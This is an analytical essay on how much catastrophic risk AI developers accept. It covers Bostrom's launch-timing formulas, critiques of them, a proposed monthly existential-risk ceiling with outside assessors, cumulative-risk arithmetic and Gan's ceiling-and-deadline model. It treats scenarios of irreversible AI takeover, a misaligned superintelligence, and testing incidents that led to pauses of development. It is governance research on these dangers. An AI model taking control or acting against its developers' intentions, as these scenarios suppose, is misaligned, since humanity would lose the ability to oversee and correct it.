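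### When to launch

Bostrom makes longer life the main prize. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by lowering everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. The break-even formula then gives a risk of 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom doesn't call a 97% risk acceptable, and told a critic on LessWrong that reading the model that way would be highly misleading. The model shows only that launching raises average life expectancy at any risk below that level. It ignores how the gains are shared, and it counts the thousandth year of a life as much as the fiftieth. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The model also compares only launching now with never launching,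 though waiting might make a launch safer.

His next model therefore lets the developer wait. The risk of a launch falls by a constant percentage each year as safety improves, while one person in 40 dies each year of ordinary causes. Another year of waiting makes success likelier, but some people die before they can benefit. At the best moment to launch, these two effects balance. Bostrom's formula for that moment implies

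risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a success (0.07%) and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the developer should launch when it reaches 19%.

The starting risk doesn't appear in this formula. A developer that starts at 50% risk waits 9.4 years and one that starts at 25% waits 2.8 years, but both launch at 19%. This fixed risk tolerance comes entirely from the wish to live longer.

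If a breakthrough suddenly cuts the starting risk from 50% to 25%, the developer launches 6.6 years sooner with the same risk at launch, so the earlier launch cancels the entire reduction. The people Bostrom counts still benefit, because about 15% of them would have died during those years. The developer launches at once only when the starting risk is below 19%, and any further reduction then lowers the risk at launch by the full amount.

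A lasting increase in the pace of safety research lowers the risk a developer accepts, because each year of waiting achieves more. If the risk falls by 20% a year instead of 10%, a developer that starts at 50% launches after 7.3 years at a risk of 10%. Someone who wants to lower the risk at launch should therefore prefer work that speeds up later safety research, such as better tools and training, to a single improvement of the same immediate size.

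The size of the prize also matters much less once the developer can wait:

| Life expectancy after success | Break-even risk, now or never | Risk at launch if the developer can wait and risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 6% |
| 400 years | 90% | 17% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 19% |

Once the prize is large, making it larger hardly changes the best time to launch, because the developer mainly wants the best chance of getting it at all. Improving life without superintelligence does change the best time. If ordinary medicine halved the present death rate, the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%, because fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom expects substantial medical gains to come slowly, but he agrees that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much longer wait.

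In a more detailed version of the model, the pace of safety research changes over time. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after a powerful system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. For many settings of the model, he finds that developers should reach that point quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years. This advice to hurry relies on a safety gain that hasn't happened yet. If the gain turned out to be small, or competition made the pause impossible, developers could not recover the time they gave up by hurrying. Bostrom observes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which leaves it little room to pause alone.

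### Whose survival counts

Bostrom's timing model resembles Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). Binder asks when to launch a superintelligent system that could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. Waiting gives safety research more time but leaves humanity exposed to those dangers. In this model, the highest risk worth taking at launch is the yearly risk from those dangers divided by the sum of that risk and the rate of safety progress.

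If safety work lowers the risk of a launch by 10% a year and the background danger of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity should accept a launch risk of up to about 1%. A government cares more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, its limit would be about 9%. An individual with Bostrom's 2.5% chance of dying in any year would accept almost 20%. All three agree about how dangerous the technology is, but the more background danger they think they face, the more launch risk they should accept.

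Binder's warning about spreading safety techniques follows from these limits. Suppose the government is waiting to launch a system because the risk is 12%. A shared technique lowers the risk to 5%, and the government launches, although humanity would be better off waiting until the risk reached 1%.

Whether the technique raises the risk depends on what would have happened without it. If the government would have waited until the risk fell to 9% and then launched, the technique lowers the risk from 9% to 5%. It raises the risk only if the extra wait would have changed the outcome, for example by letting a more careful country launch first or governments agree on a stricter limit. Binder's warning is therefore strongest where such an agreement is achievable or a careful developer has a lead.

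### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now and focuses mostly on their wellbeing instead of what they want. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a step without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

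Bostrom says at the start that he leaves future generations for later work, and concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Haggstrom considers this a way to make a bold claim and retreat from it when challenged. On LessWrong, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper carelessly, but he defended working out what a single moral view implies without endorsing the whole view.

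One LessWrong commenter compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan to kill 97% of people and give the rest very long lives. The two have equal value in the simple model, yet most people would find the plan horrifying. Anyone who cares about future generations should think the 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because it could leave nobody to have children. Bostrom replied that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't address the concern about future generations.

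Another commenter tested how much that omission matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. In the example where risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this assumption delays the launch from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cuts the risk at launch by about two thirds, from 19% to about 6%. Giving up a tenth would show only modest concern for descendants, though some participants doubted that people care much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and weak action on climate change.

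Others pointed out that some outcomes may be worse than death. If powerful people used AI to enslave everyone else, the outcome would be worth less than zero. If it is as far below zero as the present is above it, and success is worth twice the present, the break-even risk falls from 50% to 33%. Bostrom notes, however, that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the break-even risk.

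### A constant tolerance and a growing prize

In these models, a developer's risk tolerance can stay almost constant as its prize grows only if further gains soon lose their value, as for Jones's more risk-averse people, or if the developer can wait and already expects a very large prize. In a now-or-never choice, a developer that values each new gain as much as the last should accept more risk as the prize grows. Competition for market leadership makes choices closer to now-or-never, because a company that expects a rival to take the prize can't count on having it later.

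A growing prize can also lead a developer to more than offset the risk reduction from safety research. Suppose a developer has a break-even risk of 20%, and safety research halves the risk of its next system from 20% to 10%. If its limit stayed the same, it would build a stronger system with a risk of up to 20%. But if that stronger system is also worth twice as much as the present, the break-even risk rises to 50%, and the developer could accept a risk well above 20%.

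The evidence that company leaders reason this way is thin. In his slides, Jones suggests, tentatively and without data, that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. If so, the risk they accept would be closer to his one-in-three figure than to his 2%. But his model gives a reason to doubt this, because successful founders are already rich and should gain little from more income. To accept that much risk, they would need to want something else, such as longer life or a place in history.

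Haggstrom worries that Amodei will find Bostrom's argument appealing, and thinks glory and ambition drive him more than profit. This is a critic's guess about his motives, but Amodei's essays do weigh a large prize against a large danger. In one, he imagines a century of scientific progress in a decade. In another, he describes many ways AI could go terribly wrong but still argues for continuing to develop it.

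His public estimate of a 25% chance of disaster adds little. Even without rivals, a person who accepted that risk would only need to believe that success is worth at least a third more than the present, as many optimists would.

The pauses of 2026 don't show that leaders would refuse a large gamble either. Under Bostrom's formula, waiting is worthwhile even at a low risk if safety is improving very quickly. If engineers could halve the risk every month, a developer that would otherwise launch at a 19% risk should wait until the risk fell to about 0.3%. A company that stops for two weeks to repair its containment may therefore still accept very high risks when it can't reduce them so quickly.

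Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's written policies, a larger prize doesn't change the risk they accept, because their thresholds depend on how dangerous a model is and not on how much good or profit it could bring. OpenAI came closer to describing a trade-off in its account of the GPT-4 launch, but it didn't say how much more risk it would have accepted for a more useful model. Internal estimates of benefit and risk for several releases would show whether the releases with larger expected benefits also carried more estimated risk.

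## A monthly risk ceiling and the risk that adds up

Anthropic and OpenAI don't put a number on the risk they accept. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used for his race model, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government should set one for them. Its example is a rule that each company must incur "less than 1% existential risk per month". Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss, such as AI systems taking control for good. The rule would impose a fixed risk tolerance on every developer, which is what Redwood Research expected a yearly cap to do.

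### Who would judge the risk

The government would appoint several outside assessors and require companies to give them the same access as employees. Each assessor would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period. The government would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. Assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from experience with an irreversible catastrophe.

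The AI Futures Project admits that this would be hard to do well. METR's existing assessment of AI companies contains no numerical risk estimates. Companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

The 1% comes from a worked example. In it, companies going at full speed would need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. The assessments could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that is roughly 1% per company per month. The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to align. It would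 also relax the limit if China sped up, so even this tolerance would depend on a rival's pace.

The group calls 1% a month "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours. A 1% monthly risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, almost 14,000 times the aviation limit.

The AI Futures Project lists three other options, all easier to enforce:

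- **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their computing power to serve customers and none to improve models.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** At least 70% would go to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so a company that used this share to improve its models would hand the results to its competitors.
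- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to automate their research.

The group would start with the simplest option and work towards the risk limit, which it considers the best option if the government could run it competently. The think tank IFP prefers thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources into safety work or products that use existing models. IFP doesn't propose a percentage limit on risk, and says existing evidence makes the risks hard to evaluate.

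The risk limit is the fixed-risk rule, enforced from outside. The minimum shares resemble the safety-budget rule, because a company must spend a set amount on safety whatever the risk is.

### The same limit, a larger total

Cumulative risk grows even when the limit on each decision stays constant. If a company takes a 1% risk n times, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| What the company does | Times it takes the 1% risk | Cumulative risk |
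|---|---|---|
| 4 releases a year for three years | 12 | 11% |
| 12 releases a year for three years | 36 | 30% |
| 1% a month for 18 months | 18 | 17% |
| 1% a month for 30 months | 30 | 26% |

A safety advance can therefore raise the total risk even if the company takes less risk per release. Suppose that a new technique cuts the risk per release from 1% to 0.5%. If the company keeps to four releases a year, its three-year risk falls from 11% to 6%. If it uses the technique to release every month instead, the extra releases more than offset the safety gain and the three-year risk rises to 17%, even though each release carries half the earlier risk and is well inside the limit.

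A monthly limit closes this gap, because a company that releases more often must make each release safer. But it doesn't limit how many months a company continues or how many companies there are. Three companies that each run a 1% monthly risk for 18 months have a total risk of 42%, close to the 40% in the AI Futures Project's example. The assessments are supposed to slow development, and if the same three companies took 30 months at the same monthly risk, the total would be 60%. Keeping the total at 40% over 30 months would require a monthly limit of about 0.57% per company.

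A regulator could limit total risk directly. A budget of 10% for three companies over 30 months would allow each about 0.12% a month on average. Each company could use more of its share in some months and less in others, but would have to stop once that was used up. The fixed tolerance would then apply to the whole period, and a safety advance would let a company go further before stopping.

### Risk per month and risk per advance

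In the sums so far, every month is equally dangerous, whatever the company does in it. Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, separated two sources of danger. State risk comes with each month that a dangerous system exists, because someone might steal it, for example, or it might act against its developer's intentions. Step risk comes with each advance, such as training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows.

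A pause stops step risk but not state risk. Suppose half of a company's 1% monthly risk comes from the models it already has and half from training new ones. During a one-year pause, the existing models still carry a risk of 0.5% a month, or about 6% over the year. If nobody learns anything useful and the company then resumes its old path, the pause has added that 6% without reducing any other risk.

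Most of the incidents that led to the pauses of 2026 happened during testing and training, so they are closer to step risk. The danger that a government steals the weights of Mythos 5 is a state risk, and it continues while training is paused.

### The case for moving faster

Trammell, whose model shows how safety work can backfire, has also argued that slowing down can backfire. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, studied technology in general, from nuclear weapons to engineered diseases. They began with pure state risk, where the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. To find the cumulative risk:

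1. For each level of technology, multiply the hazard at that level by the time the world spends there.
2. Add up the results for all levels to get a total, H.
3. The chance of survival is exp(−H).

Faster progress shortens the time spent at each technology level without changing the hazard there, so it lowers the cumulative hazard, H. If the world must pass through a stage with a 1% yearly hazard, the risk is 18% over 20 years and about 10% over 10 years. Stopping permanently in that stage makes catastrophe eventually certain. If technology never becomes safe, H is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed.

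They then let society give up consumption to reduce risk. While it is poor, it takes no precautions and the hazard rises with technology. As it gets richer, it values survival more relative to consumption, as in Jones's model, so it gives up consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Faster growth brings that safer period forward. In their illustrative simulation, today's hazard is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

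This outcome requires extra consumption to lose value faster than it does under the log utility in Jones's model. If it loses value more slowly than that, the society's best policy in this model settles at a constant yearly hazard, and this permanently fixed risk tolerance makes a catastrophe certain eventually. A cap of 1% a month would likewise make sense only for a short period, since it allows a cumulative risk of 70% over ten years.

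Step risk complicates the case for speed. If each new technology carries the same danger whenever it arrives, speed doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping before the dangerous advances would reduce it. If making two advances at once is more dangerous than making them in turn, faster progress raises the risk. But faster progress can lower the risk when one precaution protects against several advances at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works however many laboratories are running risky experiments. Safety equipment doesn't have this property, because every laboratory needs its own.

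In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes a passage from this version that allows for advances becoming more dangerous when they come faster. In that case, the safest growth rate can be limited, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.

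The argument is much weaker for a single company that speeds up AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a speedup of every technology that affects risk, including the defensive ones. In one of their examples, part of the protection improves with time rather than with technology, and faster progress can reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI safety may be partly like this, if it depends on researchers who need a certain number of years. A company that releases a stronger model six months early doesn't make their work finish sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may well do more good than changing the pace of everything.

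*Superintelligence* recommends speeding up some technologies and slowing others in this way, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the idea to the timing of AI. If governments also slowed the other dangerous technologies, they could delay superintelligence to give safety researchers more time without exposing people to those technologies for longer.

A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raised a different problem. If the present risk is low and a very high peak lies ahead, stagnation might be better than advancing towards the peak. Suppose the present hazard is 0.01% a year and the peak means five years at 10% a year. Stagnation would take 5,000 years to accumulate as much risk as crossing the peak. Beyond that point stagnation is riskier, but the difference is too distant to matter to someone deciding whether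 to wait for another decade of safety research.

### How long a ceiling takes to meet

Whether slowing down helps therefore depends on what safety research achieves in the extra time. Gan tries to quantify this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an unreviewed working paper from November 2026. He models one lab that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The lab's safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model.

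Gan's regulator makes two promises. The hazard will stay under a monthly ceiling, and no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Using the AI Futures Project's example, he works out how long the ceiling takes to meet:

1. The ceiling is 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.
2. With no safety knowledge at all, merely operating the final model would create a hazard of 2.8 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would come within 11 days on average.
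3. That hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it almost six times.
4. If the lab put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. Meeting the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
5. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay.

The 17.2 months fit into the 30 as long as safety research achieves at least 57% as much per month as Gan assumes. Below that, no plan could keep both promises.

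Fitting both in also depends on the order of the work. Gan's lab spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. The lab keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

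Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of the lab's services over five years. The table compares the plan with others for the case where safety research is exactly as productive as Gan assumes.

| Plan | Keeps both promises? | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | No | 75% | 0% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | Yes | 2% | 13% |
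| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% for safety | No, it breaks the ceiling | 9% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% for safety | Yes | 8% | 4.1% |

These low risks come from the safety work that the lab does in advance, and the ceiling alone would not guarantee them. A lab that ran a risk of 4.9% a month for the full 30 months would keep both promises and still have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed.

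Something similar happens in Gan's simulations when safety research is only half as productive as he assumes. A lab that slows down whenever it reaches the ceiling finishes 25 months late instead of 12, and its chance of catastrophe is 6.6 percentage points higher than at full speed. This is probably because the lab spends many more months near the ceiling, even though no single month exceeds it.

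The other proposals can also raise risk if safety research achieves nothing. Gan finds that the minimum shares of computing power would then add 5.4 points, and a rule requiring older models for AI research would add 16.8. Both increase state risk because the lab spends more time with dangerous models and learns nothing from it.

An early pause can let the lab learn while its models are still weak, and in Gan's basic scenario the best time to start a 12-month pause is immediately. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive by the end, and half the early knowledge stopped being useful, the best time to start would be just after nine months. Even then, waiting would only lower the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

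### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs are judgments, as in his race model, and he takes the main ones from the AI Futures Project's example. He gets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the fall from 75% to 40%. The 17.2 months therefore depend on a guess about a regime that doesn't exist.

He checked some alternative assumptions. The required productivity is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5%, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, customers lose 43% of five-year services instead of 13% under the plan that puts all spare computing power into safety. If half the safety knowledge becomes useless as models improve, that plan requires safety research to be more productive than he assumes.

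The model also leaves out the companies' likely resistance. It assumes that the lab obeys the rule, that the regulator sees the true hazard, and that there is no race, unlike Gan's model, in which labs compete for a prize. The general result is more reliable than the figures. A strict ceiling requires a certain amount of safety knowledge, and a short deadline may not leave enough time to gather it.

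### What a ceiling does to the incentive

A ceiling gives a company that has reached it a strong commercial reason to do safety research, because the research lets it go faster without exceeding the ceiling. In the invented example where risk is capability divided by safety, a company at a 1% limit that doubled its safety could also double its capability. In a race without a ceiling, a company would gain much less from the same work.

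The AI Futures Project also expects that a ceiling would give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, because each company's risk would fall. Companies would also have a reason to pay for expensive monitoring and to plan who withdraws a model that misbehaves.

But the company's reward is permission to raise the risk back to the ceiling, so the offset is built into the rule. Under a rule that sets minimum shares of computing power, doubling safety would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, and the company couldn't respond by putting more computing power into capability research. However, it would have less reason to do good safety research, because the rule is based on computing power, not results. A regulator has to choose between a rule that rewards safety advances and one that keeps more of the benefit for the public.

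The ceiling also gives companies too little reason to start long-term safety research early. In Gan's scenario, a lab at full speed doesn't reach the ceiling until month 13. A company that thinks only about next month's assessment has no reason to do extra safety work before then, although his plan requires a year of it at the start. The AI Futures Project concedes that its limit may not adequately encourage long-term safety research. A company that plans years ahead would start early anyway, unless it expects the government to relax the limit.

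A company could also get more room without making its systems safer, by persuading the assessors that the risk is lower or by helping them measure it more precisely so that they need a smaller margin for error. It might also keep a safety technique to itself, because under a binding ceiling, sharing it would let rivals speed up too. That would work against the cooperation the AI Futures Project hopes for. Whether the incentive to withhold or to cooperate would be stronger probably depends on whether the companies need each other's agreement to use the safer method.

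A regulator could try to divide the benefit of each safety advance between the company and the public. If research halved the risk, the regulator could lower the ceiling from 1% to 0.75%. The company could then raise capability by half instead of doubling it, and the public would keep half of the safety gain. But a company that expected a stricter limit after every advance would have less reason to do safety research or to tell the regulator about its results.
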